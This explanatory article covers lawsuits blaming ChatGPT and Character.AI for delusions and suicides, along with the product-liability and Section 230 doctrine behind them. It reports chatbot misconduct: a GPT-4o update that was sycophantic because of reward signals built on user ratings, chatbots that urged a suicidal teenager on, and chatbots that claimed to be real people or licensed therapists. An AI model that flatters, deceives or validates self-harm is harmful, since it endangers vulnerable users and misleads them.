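# The "AI injury" lawyers: how plaintiffs' firms built the ChatGPT harm cases against OpenAI

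## What the lawsuits claim and how injury lawyers bring them

Early in 2026 The Schenk Law Firm, which was advertising its lawyers as "AI injury attorneys", sued OpenAI on behalf of Darian DeCruise, a student at Morehouse College in Georgia. DeCruise alleges that conversations with ChatGPT drew him into delusions in 2025 that ended in a breakdown and a hospital stay. Creative Collaboration's *‘AI injury attorneys’ sue ChatGPT in another AI psychosis case* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article, counted the suit as the eleventh of its kind against OpenAI. Other plaintiffs include people who survived delusions of their own and the families of people who died by suicide.

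"AI injury" is a law-firm marketing term for physical, mental or financial harm that someone blames on an AI product. The law has no such category, so the lawyers who use the term rely mostly on product liability, a much older body of law that makes manufacturers pay when their defective products hurt people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also announced their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026.

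### ChatGPT, GPT-4o and the April 2025 update

ChatGPT answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, software that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes a reply by predicting what is likely to come next. OpenAI updates and replaces the model while keeping the product's name, so ChatGPT's behaviour can change considerably from one month to the next. Most of the suits concern GPT-4o, one of these models. OpenAI's announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (13 May 2024), presented it as a step towards "much more natural human-computer interaction", able to answer speech about as quickly as a person does.

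The defect that plaintiffs most often allege in GPT-4o is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong or in danger. Ordinary training can produce it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One of those signals is whether users like an answer, and people often like agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as answers that fit the quirks of the people grading them without really improving.

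OpenAI has documented one episode of this in detail. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update.

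By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote that the withdrawn version had aimed to please by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among the resulting safety concerns. It said the launch was "the wrong call". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

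This is unusually good material for a plaintiff's lawyer because OpenAI itself describes a harmful behavior, the training choices that probably produced it, and the doubts it overrode. But the update was live for less than a week, while Tech Justice Law's summary of one of the death cases, *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, describes harmful exchanges over months. Plaintiffs in cases like this have to show that the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI considered more balanced and kept in service were also defective.

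OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) gave commercial reasons, saying that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company had removed the model once before, when it released GPT-5. It brought GPT-4o back after some paying users asked for its conversational style and warmth, which are much the same qualities that the plaintiffs' lawyers describe as a hazard.

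### What "AI psychosis" means

Press reports often describe these cases as "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a medical diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, treat the term as provisional and note that the reported cases involve delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought, which are also typical of psychotic illness. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suits, prefers "AI delusional disorders" on its case page (Tech Justice Law, 2025). That term sounds more clinical because delusional disorder is a real diagnosis, but "AI delusional disorder" isn't one.

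In psychiatry, a delusion is a false idea that a person holds with complete conviction. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis describes conviction as a scale from 1 to 100%, with only the top of the scale counting as a delusion. In his account, a chatbot usually reinforces an idea that the person already half believes, which increases their conviction, and rarely introduces the idea. Girgis adds that a chatbot's encouragement of suicidal thoughts is technically not psychosis, although people often group the two because both involve the same reinforcement. The term "AI psychosis" therefore fits DeCruise's allegations reasonably well but many of the death cases badly.

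The psychiatrist John Torous has proposed asking the narrower question of what part the chatbot played. He sets out four roles in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

- **Catalyst:** the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them.
- **Amplifier:** it worsens symptoms in someone who already has a documented history.
- **Co-author:** it helps build a story, over time, that encourages the user towards risky acts.
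- **Object:** it becomes what the delusion is about, as when a user decides that it is conscious.

These distinctions matter in court because a plaintiff has to prove that the product caused the harm. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*, the plaintiffs in seven suits from November 2025 allege harm even to people with no earlier mental health problems. That is the catalyst role, which Torous considers very rare and very hard to prove. The amplifier role may be easier to prove, and it can still support a claim, because under ordinary injury law a defendant who worsens an existing condition is liable for the worsening. But the damages may be smaller, and the defense will argue that the illness would have taken the same course anyway. Researchers have not settled whether chatbots alone cause psychosis.

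### The legal claims, explained with a space heater

Suppose a company sells a portable electric heater that keeps heating after someone knocks it over. One falls against a curtain and starts a fire that burns the heater's owner.

The owner's strongest claim is usually *strict liability*, under which a maker must pay for injuries caused by a defective product, however careful it was. The owner would allege a *design defect*, meaning that every heater of this model is unreasonably dangerous because it has no tip-over switch. A single heater with a loose wire would instead have a *manufacturing defect*. California courts use two tests for design defects. A jury can decide whether the heater was as safe as an ordinary buyer would expect, or it can weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, taking into account what a safer alternative would have cost. Under the second test, once the owner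 shows that the design caused the burns, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

*Failure to warn* is a separate claim that, even if the design is acceptable, the company knew or should have known that a fallen heater keeps heating and put no warning on the box. *Negligence* concerns the company's conduct. The owner argues that the company didn't test what happens when the heater tips over before selling it, as a reasonably careful firm would have. Under *negligence per se*, if a safety statute requires tip-over switches, the owner can use the violation itself to show carelessness, provided that lawmakers wrote the statute to prevent this kind of harm to this kind of person. If the owner dies, the spouse and children can sue for *wrongful death* to be compensated for their own loss, and the estate can usually also pursue the claim that the owner would have had.

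The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT's design is defective because it is sycophantic and has weak safeguards, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm that defends companies, the plaintiffs in one case also allege that OpenAI knew ChatGPT's humanlike manner hid its limits and encouraged people to use it in place of human support, but did not adequately warn them. Those plaintiffs add what McGuireWoods calls an unconventional consumer claim, that ChatGPT in effect practices psychotherapy without a license.

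The negligence per se claims rely on a criminal law against aiding suicide. California's version applies to a person who "deliberately" aids, advises or encourages a suicide, and it is far from clear how a court would find that a company acted deliberately when its software produced the words. Some complaints also use the names of crimes, such as assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, but these are civil suits and nobody can go to prison as a result.

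The heater comparison fails in two ways. A heater is clearly a product, but OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes. The difference matters because strict liability applies to products and generally not to services. Chatbot companies can also argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, or that they are covered by Section 230, the 1996 law protecting online services from liability for what others post. Plaintiffs' lawyers draft their complaints with these defenses in mind. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a briefing from another corporate law firm, describes complaints that focus on guardrails, default settings and marketing, to keep the argument about how the company built the system rather than any particular sentence it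 produced.

The other difficulty is identifying the defect. An engineer can point to where the heater's switch should be, but even developers understand little about why a model chooses particular words, according to Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. National Law Review quotes him and suggests that the usual search for a feasible safer design may not suit such a product. That seems too pessimistic about the plaintiffs' chances on this point. A jury can find that one way of training a model is more dangerous than another without knowing why the model wrote a particular sentence. In April 2025, OpenAI itself compared two versions of GPT-4o, judged one unsafe to keep, and restored the other within days. However, that comparison doesn't identify a safer alternative to the restored version.

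### How an injury suit runs

Most people with a serious injury can't pay a lawyer by the hour, so US injury firms work for a *contingency fee*, a share of whatever the client recovers, often a third or more. Wisner Baum, a firm that takes ChatGPT cases, tells prospective clients that they owe nothing if it doesn't obtain compensation. The firm bears the risk of losing and usually advances the cost of expert witnesses, so it has good reason to choose cases with grave harm, strong records and a defendant that can pay. ChatGPT cases can have all three, and the conversations often survive as written logs.

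The suit begins with a *complaint*, which sets out the plaintiff's version of events and the legal claims. No court has yet tested either. A complaint can quote chat logs selectively, and the defendant may not present a fuller version until much later.

In a California court the defendant may respond with a *demurrer*, the equivalent of a motion to dismiss in federal court. The heater company would argue that even if everything in the complaint is true, the law gives the owner no remedy. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only the legal question. A plaintiff who survives a demurrer can continue the case but hasn't proved anything yet, so when Wisner Baum advertises that courts "are allowing these claims to proceed", that doesn't mean the plaintiffs have proved their claims.

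The next stage is *discovery*, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. The heater owner's lawyers would look for a memo showing that an engineer asked for a switch and a manager refused. In AI cases, K&L Gates expects testing records, monitoring signals and histories of changes to the system to be central. The change histories could matter more than they would for a heater, because OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within the model's first year, and the lawyers must work out which version a person was using on a given night. The defense will want the user's medical history and the rest of the conversations.

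After discovery, the defendant can ask the judge to end the case, arguing that the evidence is too weak to go to a jury. If that fails, the parties settle or go to trial. Most injury cases settle, often on confidential terms and without an admission of fault, so a settlement is little evidence of who was right. At trial, the plaintiff must show that the claims are more likely true than not. The usual remedy is money, but a court can also order the defendant to make changes. The Lanier Law Firm's *OpenAI Suicide Lawsuit* describes one family, the Shamblins, asking for clear warnings, independent monitoring and fixed safeguards against discussion of self-harm.

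### Why single suits grow into mass litigation

If one heater of this model causes a fire, others probably will. Suppose 400 owners sue. Each needs the same engineering expert and company memos, which might cost a single owner more than the suit recovers, but together they can share the expense. The company also benefits because its engineers testify once instead of 400 times and it avoids contradictory orders from dozens of judges.

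A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected, rarely suits personal injuries because cause and damages must be decided for each person. In lawsuits over heater fires, for example, one owner may have left the heater beside a curtain, another may have had a faulty socket, and a third may have been frightened but unhurt. Courts therefore keep the suits separate but manage them together.

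California uses a *Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding*, or JCCP, to put similar suits from different counties before one judge. The San Francisco court ordered one for twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (JCCP 5431). The federal counterpart is *multidistrict litigation*, or MDL, in which a panel of judges sends similar federal cases to one court for pretrial proceedings. Unresolved cases normally return to the courts where they started, whereas a JCCP judge can also keep the cases for trial.

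To avoid holding 400 heater trials, the judge and lawyers pick a few cases for early *bellwether trials*. The verdicts decide only those cases, but both sides learn how juries react to the evidence and roughly how much they award for a burn or a death, and can use this to negotiate over the rest. The choice of cases matters because one with unusually damning memos or an unusually sympathetic plaintiff is a poor guide to the others. Critics of mass litigation complain that weak claims can be paid along with strong ones, since a defendant facing hundreds of suits may settle them all without examining each closely.

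Grouping the cases favors firms that already know how to run them, and five names recur in the suits and the advertising around them:

- **Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC)**, which Matthew Bergman founded in Seattle in 2021, made its name representing families against Meta and TikTok, according to TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*.
- **Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP)**, called Tech Justice Law in 2026, is a litigation and advocacy group under Meetali Jain that brings cases jointly with SMVLC.
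- **Edelson PC**, by its own account a firm with a reputation in privacy and consumer technology, represents the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine in what Edelson calls the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI.
- **The Lanier Law Firm**, in practice since 1990, offers to take what it calls AI-assisted suicide lawsuits without upfront costs.
- **The Schenk Law Firm**, which represents DeCruise, also handles conventional personal injury work, according to *The Schenk Law Firm, LLP*, an unofficial encyclopedia entry.

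## The social-media addiction cases that supplied the method

SMVLC worked out most of its approach to the ChatGPT cases several years earlier, in suits against the companies behind Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The plaintiffs, mostly teenagers and their parents, allege that the companies designed these apps to be addictive and that the addiction led to depression, eating disorders, self-harm and sometimes suicide. By 2026 more than 10,000 individuals and almost 800 school districts had such cases pending across the United States, and one case had produced a verdict against Meta and Google.

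### Matthew Bergman's move from asbestos

Matthew Bergman had never litigated an internet case before 2021, according to Pirate Wires, a technology publication. He had worked on cases about asbestos, a mineral once common in insulation that can cause cancer decades after people breathe in its fibers. He represented a defendant in his first asbestos trial and switched to representing plaintiffs two years later. *The Lawyer Suing Social-Media Companies On Behalf of Kids* (TIME, 2025) reports that he spent 30 years suing asbestos companies and recovered more than $1 billion for clients. A press release from Social Media Victims Law Center gives a similar figure, over $975 million, and lists Bergman Draper Oslund Udo as another firm he founded.

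Asbestos lawyers won large sums partly because the manufacturers' own files showed that the companies had known of the danger. In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research on teenagers' mental health and testified to Congress. Bergman saw the same kind of evidence in the leaked files. "This really was asbestos all over again," he told the Guardian, in an interview that Taipei Times (2024) reprinted. But Pirate Wires argues that the leak suggested, and did not prove, that Facebook knew of harm to adolescents.

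Bergman admits that the comparison is imperfect. Asbestos takes decades to make people ill, he told the Guardian, and nobody gets addicted to it. He thinks these differences make social media companies look worse. Another difference, though, helps the companies. Many of his asbestos clients had mesothelioma, a rare cancer usually caused by asbestos, so the diagnosis itself was evidence of the cause. Depression is common among teenagers and has many causes, so a lawyer can't conclude from the diagnosis that Instagram was responsible. Every court that has handled these cases has had to deal with that problem or put it off.

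SMVLC opened that November. Bergman hired Laura Marquez-Garrett, a corporate litigator, who told TIME that he at first paid her salary from his savings. One early client, Tammy Rodriguez of Connecticut, saw an advertisement for the firm after her 11-year-old daughter, Selena, died by suicide. Rodriguez sued Snap, Meta and TikTok, and says she has paid the firm nothing.

By November 2025 the firm had more than 4,000 clients, according to TIME, although a biography from Lewis & Clark Law School, where Bergman has taught, says more than 2,500. By then the firm had settled only one social-media case, for a seven-figure sum. An unnamed source at Meta told Pirate Wires that Bergman was an "ambulance chaser" who ran a class-action factory. The cases aren't class actions, but the firm does depend on volume, and for its first four years it carried thousands of cases that brought in very little money.

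### The route around Section 230

Section 230 says that an online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another". Congress passed it in 1996, partly to overrule a New York court that had held an internet service responsible for users' posts because it deleted some of them. Under that ruling, a company was safer if it moderated nothing. Section 230 removed the added legal risk of moderating, and it also blocked most suits over what users post.

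Earlier plaintiffs had usually complained that a company failed to take down bullying or sexual material that someone had posted. Those suits failed because deciding what to take down is what publishers do. Bergman's suits are about design. Suppose a 13-year-old's phone buzzes at two in the morning because somebody liked her photo, and she opens the app and scrolls until four. Suing over a cruel comment she read there would treat the company as the comment's publisher, so SMVLC would sue over the notification and the endless feed, which the company built.

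Other plaintiffs had tried this theory before Bergman made it famous. TIME notes that they brought product-liability suits against Myspace in 2009 and the dating app Grindr in 2017, and that courts dismissed both under Section 230. That changed with a decision in a case that other lawyers had brought.

### *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021)

Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car ran off the road at more than 110 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which displays the user's speed on a photo or video. Snapchat also gives users trophies and other rewards without saying how to earn them. The parents of two of the men alleged that many users believed a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would earn a reward. They also alleged that Snap should have known this from news stories, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents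 and another lawsuit. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving, but the parents said the warning had not worked.

The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision in May 2021. Wardlaw's opinion in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) applies a three-part test, under which Section 230 protects a defendant only if

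1. it provides an interactive computer service,
2. the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and
3. the information at issue came from somebody else.

Snap plainly ran such a service. But the parents sued it as a manufacturer, and a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product does not involve editing or removing posts. Snap could have met that duty without changing anything its users created. The third condition failed too, because Snap itself made the filter and the reward system.

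Snap argued that the claim depended on users sending their speeds to one another. Wardlaw answered that publishing is a cause of nearly everything on a social network, and that this alone doesn't make every claim a claim about publishing. Her answer became very useful to later plaintiffs, because there is always some content on a social media app when harm occurs.

Wardlaw limited the decision in a footnote, writing that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the young men other people's speeding videos, even if those videos had encouraged them. EFF, a digital-rights group, stresses this limit, saying that a company can lose its protection over a defective tool only if the plaintiffs don't blame it for what other people make with the tool. Snap had also argued that the parents never properly connected the filter to the crash, but the judges left that question to the trial court.

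The law professor Eric Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, objects that the filter existed only to help users create content, so the court's distinction between tool and content was already unclear. He has a point about the filter, but *Lemmon* is still an easy case compared with the addiction suits, because a driver can chase a speed record without seeing anyone else's post, while people scroll for hours only when there are posts to see.

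### Two judges, two different results in 2023

By 2023, two judges were overseeing the addiction suits. Carolyn Kuhl had the California state cases in Los Angeles (JCCP 5255), and Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had the federal cases in Northern California (MDL 3047). The companies asked both judges to dismiss the suits.

Kuhl ruled first, on 13 October 2023. The plaintiffs had filed a 300-page master complaint with 13 claims, and each family added a short form listing its injuries and the apps involved. The companies asked the court to dismiss the master complaint and three sample short forms as legally insufficient. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Kuhl dismissed all four product-liability claims, which covered defective design and failure to warn.

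Kuhl compared the use of product liability here to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole", and her reasons matter for any later suit over software. Strict liability developed around mass-produced goods that buyers could not inspect, and its tests depend on the product staying the same. People expect a lawn mower to cut grass without injuring them. They have no such shared expectation of Facebook, because a grandmother wants photographs of her grandchildren, a business wants customers, and the algorithm keeps changing what each of them sees. The plaintiffs pointed out that California courts had applied product liability to electricity and to printed air-navigation charts. Kuhl replied that a wrong chart misleads every pilot in the same way.

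She kept the ordinary negligence claim. The plaintiffs had described features that could harm children whatever they were watching: continuous scrolling, videos that play automatically, notifications at night, image filters, and private accounts that children could hide from their parents. Relying on *Lemmon*, Kuhl held that Section 230 did not cover these features. The companies argued that users stay for the content, and she accepted that a jury might well agree, but at this stage she had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true. In California, a judge can't use a demurrer to remove only part of a claim, so one good theory of negligence saved the whole claim, including allegations about pro-anorexia posts that Section 230 might otherwise have blocked.

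The free-speech argument failed for a similar reason. The companies compared themselves to the record label in *McCollum v. CBS*, where a California court rejected a suit that blamed song lyrics for a suicide. Kuhl thought the design features were more like the paper and binding of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets than the poems. She also cited a case in which a radio station was held liable for a fatal crash after it offered cash prizes to listeners who raced across the city. The binding comparison is strained, since a binding doesn't determine which poem comes next, but Kuhl only had to decide whether the plaintiffs might have a case.

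On causation, the companies compared the plaintiffs to a teenager who attends several high schools and then sues them all without saying which one hurt him. Kuhl answered that each plaintiff had named the apps they used and the injuries they suffered, and that how much each app contributed was a question for later.

The remaining claims did less well, though Kuhl allowed a claim that Meta fraudulently concealed risks. She dismissed claims that Meta had misrepresented its safety, because no plaintiff described relying on its promises. She also dismissed a claim over weak age checks, because they left children no worse off than no checks at all, and a claim of negligence per se, which reappears in the ChatGPT suits.

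Gonzalez Rogers ruled the next month. JURIST's *California federal judge rejects social media platforms’ effort to dismiss lawsuit* (2023) reports that she, too, refused to dismiss the negligence claims under Section 230 or the First Amendment, and found that the companies owed users a duty as product makers. She considered each alleged defect separately rather than asking whether a whole platform was a product. She let product claims over weak parental controls and age checks proceed, but held that Section 230 barred design claims over the endless feed, which Kuhl had allowed. Lieff Cabraser's *Meta/Facebook/Instagram Snapchat YouTube TikTok Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, a plaintiffs' firm's page for possible clients, says that she rejected the attempt to dismiss. This is true of the litigation as a whole, but the page omits the design claims she barred.

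One court let the plaintiffs pursue negligence but not product liability, while the other allowed product liability claims but not over the endless feed. Lawyers drafting new complaints therefore had good reason to plead both theories and list many separate features, so that a case could survive the loss of several of them.

Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, disagreed "vigorously" with both rulings and doubted that they would survive appeal. Other courts have been less receptive, including a New York appeals court that rejected a suit over recommendation algorithms and warned of "the end of the Internet as we know it", as quoted by Legal Newsline. Kuhl's own *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (July 2024) dealt with allegations about dangerous online challenges and misconduct by other users, and identified features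 that Section 230 kept out of the case.

### *K.G.M. v. Meta*: the first verdict

Before any jury could hear a case, the plaintiffs needed scientific evidence of causation. Lawyers ask separately whether a product can cause this kind of injury at all and whether it injured this person. In September 2025 Kuhl allowed 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on the first question to testify, according to Law.com's *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). The companies had argued that much of the research measured the effects of harmful posts. Mekelburg, in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, quotes Kuhl calling it "unsurprising" that some posts harm children. She let the experts testify so long as the plaintiffs didn't seek to hold the companies liable for allowing those posts to exist. Kuhl decided only that a jury could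 hear the experts' opinions, and did not find that social media causes depression.

The companies then asked for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence was too weak or that Section 230 ended the case. Kuhl refused on 5 November 2025. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that Kuhl sent three cases to bellwether trials, the first to begin on 27 January 2026.

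The plaintiff in that case was a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. At six she started using YouTube, at ten the app that became TikTok, and at 11 Snapchat. She sued in 2023, at 17, alleging that infinite scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations had made her use the apps compulsively and had caused anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in her appearance. Snap and TikTok settled before trial, leaving Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, as defendants.

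W. Mark Lanier of The Lanier Law Firm, which now also advertises for ChatGPT clients, represented her at trial. Bergman also represents the family, according to Lewis & Clark Law School. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified. Meta blamed K.G.M.'s difficulties on turmoil in her family. YouTube said it was not a social media company and had not designed its features to be addictive.

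On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their apps. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million. The Social Media Victims Law Center says in *Matthew Bergman Recognized in The Trial Lawyer Magazine* (2026) that the jurors blamed design features, namely the constant notifications, the endless feed and videos that play by themselves. They decided that these had been a "substantial factor" in making K.G.M. anxious and depressed and in her compulsive use of the apps.

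Because of that phrase, she could win despite Meta's evidence about her family. California doesn't require a plaintiff to show that the defendant was the only cause of an injury, or even the main one. A jury can believe that a child had a hard home life and also that an app made her condition considerably worse. The same rule would help a ChatGPT user who was already ill.

Six million dollars is a trivial sum for Meta, but about 1,600 plaintiffs have cases in the California proceeding, and the same award to each would total $9.6 billion. Nobody should expect that total, since a bellwether may not be typical, but it shows why both sides cared so much about one case. The verdict doesn't bind any other court, but Bergman called it a "watershed moment" and said it gave families elsewhere a precedent to point to.

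Critics disputed the distinction between design and content. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, asked readers to imagine Instagram with all the same features but only videos of paint drying. Nobody would be addicted, he argued, so the content must cause the harm. Goldman likewise called the distinction illusory, arguing that choosing how to present other people's posts is an editorial decision.

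Masnick's example shows that the features need content to work, but not that they add nothing. A useful test would compare how much children use the same interesting posts with and without autoplay, endless scrolling and late-night notifications. If they used the version without those features much less, the design itself would be contributing to their use. Goldman's objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on what causes the harm. If arranging posts in an endless feed is publishing, Section 230 may protect it however harmful it is, and Gonzalez Rogers had already taken that view of the feed.

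An appeals court will now have to consider the question. Kuhl denied the companies' post-trial motions in June 2026, and both appealed in July.

### What happened after the verdict

On 10 August 2026 the companies also lost in the Ninth Circuit, though on narrow grounds. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the judges held that they had no jurisdiction over Meta's appeal at this stage, because Section 230 can be a defense to liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026) reported that the decision let thousands of suits go forward, and CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* said it could lead to a flood of litigation.

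The distinction matters because a defendant in federal court normally has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Courts make an exception for some kinds of immunity from suit, since a trial would destroy the protection the defendant is claiming. Meta doesn't get that exception, so it must either settle or go through discovery and trial before an appeals court decides whether Section 230 protected it. This gives plaintiffs considerable leverage even if their reading of the law turns out to be wrong.

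Some defendants have settled. SMVLC's July 2026 article mentions a settlement between Meta and a Kentucky school district. It also cites a $375 million verdict that New Mexico's attorney general won against Meta for misleading consumers about safety. That was a state consumer-protection case, so it offers little evidence about whether an individual can prove that an app made her ill.

School districts have had a harder time in California's courts. They sue over what pupils' problems cost them, so their harm is less direct than that of the child who uses the app. Kuhl ruled against four districts in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Opinion and Order* (2024). In November 2026 a state appeals court declined to revive claims by four districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that the judges agreed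 with the lower court that the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance. The ruling doesn't stop young users from suing over their own injuries.

More bellwether trials are coming in Los Angeles. In late September 2026 the two sides argued over what evidence those juries should hear, including alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. After *K.G.M.*, the companies have a clear reason to want such evidence. If they can't keep design claims away from a jury, their best remaining argument is that something else in the plaintiff's life caused the harm.

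### The parts of the method

SMVLC took this approach to chatbots, first against Character.AI and then against OpenAI, where Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) names memory, simulated empathy and sycophancy as the harmful design features. The method has five parts:

- Design framing: the lawyers blame features that the company built and keep other users' posts out of the claim as far as they can.
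- Internal documents: they use the company's own research and messages to show that it knew of the risk. SMVLC says that some of its heavily footnoted complaints run to 160 pages.
- Many similar plaintiffs: families share one set of general allegations and experts, and each adds its own injuries.
- Coordination: a single judge decides the common legal questions, so one favorable ruling on Section 230 can keep hundreds of cases alive.
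- Bellwethers: early verdicts such as the one in *K.G.M.* put pressure on the companies to settle the rest.

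## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the first chatbot death suit

SMVLC first used this approach against a chatbot in October 2024, when it and TJLP sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. Their client was Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. A federal judge had to consider whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech, though the case never reached a jury.

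### Tech Justice Law Project

Meetali Jain founded TJLP in 2023, according to a University of Mississippi biography (2025). Like Bergman, she came to these cases from a different kind of law. Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team* describes how she first worked for detainees accused of terrorism, including some at Guantanamo Bay, and later campaigned on disinformation and worked in US technology policy.

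The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) raises money from donors. Its *Donate Now* page describes it as a legal initiative of Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit watchdog, but doesn't name any large funders. Idealist's *Tech Justice Law Project* listing gives TJLP's mission as making law and policy "fit for the digital age".

A commercial firm like SMVLC gets paid when its clients recover money, so a good settlement is a success even if the terms are secret and the law doesn't change. A group that wants to change the law gains much less from a secret settlement than from a published ruling or a new statute. But the client, not her lawyers, decides whether to settle. Garcia's case fit both organizations' goals because she wanted to win damages and to stop Character.AI from training its models on children's data.

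TJLP has ties to plaintiffs' firms. Its advisers include a partner at Motley Rice, and it later worked with Edelson on the *Raine* case.

### What Garcia alleged

In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarizes the allegations in Garcia's complaint, which Judge Anne Conway had to assume were true.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, an early language model for conversation, at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. The two men left that November and founded Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI about a year later. Google began supplying the company with computing power in 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model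 and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that they had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules.

Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children of 12. He talked mostly to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He also used a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within a few months he had become withdrawn and had quit the basketball team. A human therapist who did not know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

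His parents took his phone away in February 2024. He found it five days later and told the Daenerys character that he could come home to it right away. It urged him to, and he died soon after.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She later dropped Alphabet from the suit. According to Tech Policy Press, her claims included strict product liability, negligence, negligence per se, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She complained that the app did not check ages and gave users no way to report a harmful character or block indecent material. She also objected to how human the characters seemed. They stuttered, wrote "Uhm", displayed the dots that show someone typing, and often insisted that they were real people. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee,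 Garcia (2025) cited another feature, "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

### Words from the company's own system

In the social media cases, other users had written the cruel comments and pro-anorexia posts. Section 230 protects a service only when someone else provided the information, and no one else wrote what the Daenerys character told Sewell. Character.AI users can create characters by typing in a name and a description, but Garcia alleged that the replies depended mainly on the company's own programming and training data. The defenses Conway considered did not include Section 230.

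This helped Garcia, but it created a problem that the social media plaintiffs had mostly avoided by keeping posts out of their claims. Garcia's lawyers couldn't leave out the conversations, because the words the product generated were what had allegedly harmed her son. The company can argue that words its system wrote are its own protected expression. Courts are also reluctant to treat words and ideas as products.

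ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that Character.AI relied on the 1980s suit over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", which the social media companies had also cited to Kuhl. She had answered that notifications and scrolling are more like a book's binding than its poems, but a chatbot's sentences are much closer to the poems.

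### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, and on 21 May 2025 she refused for every claim but one.

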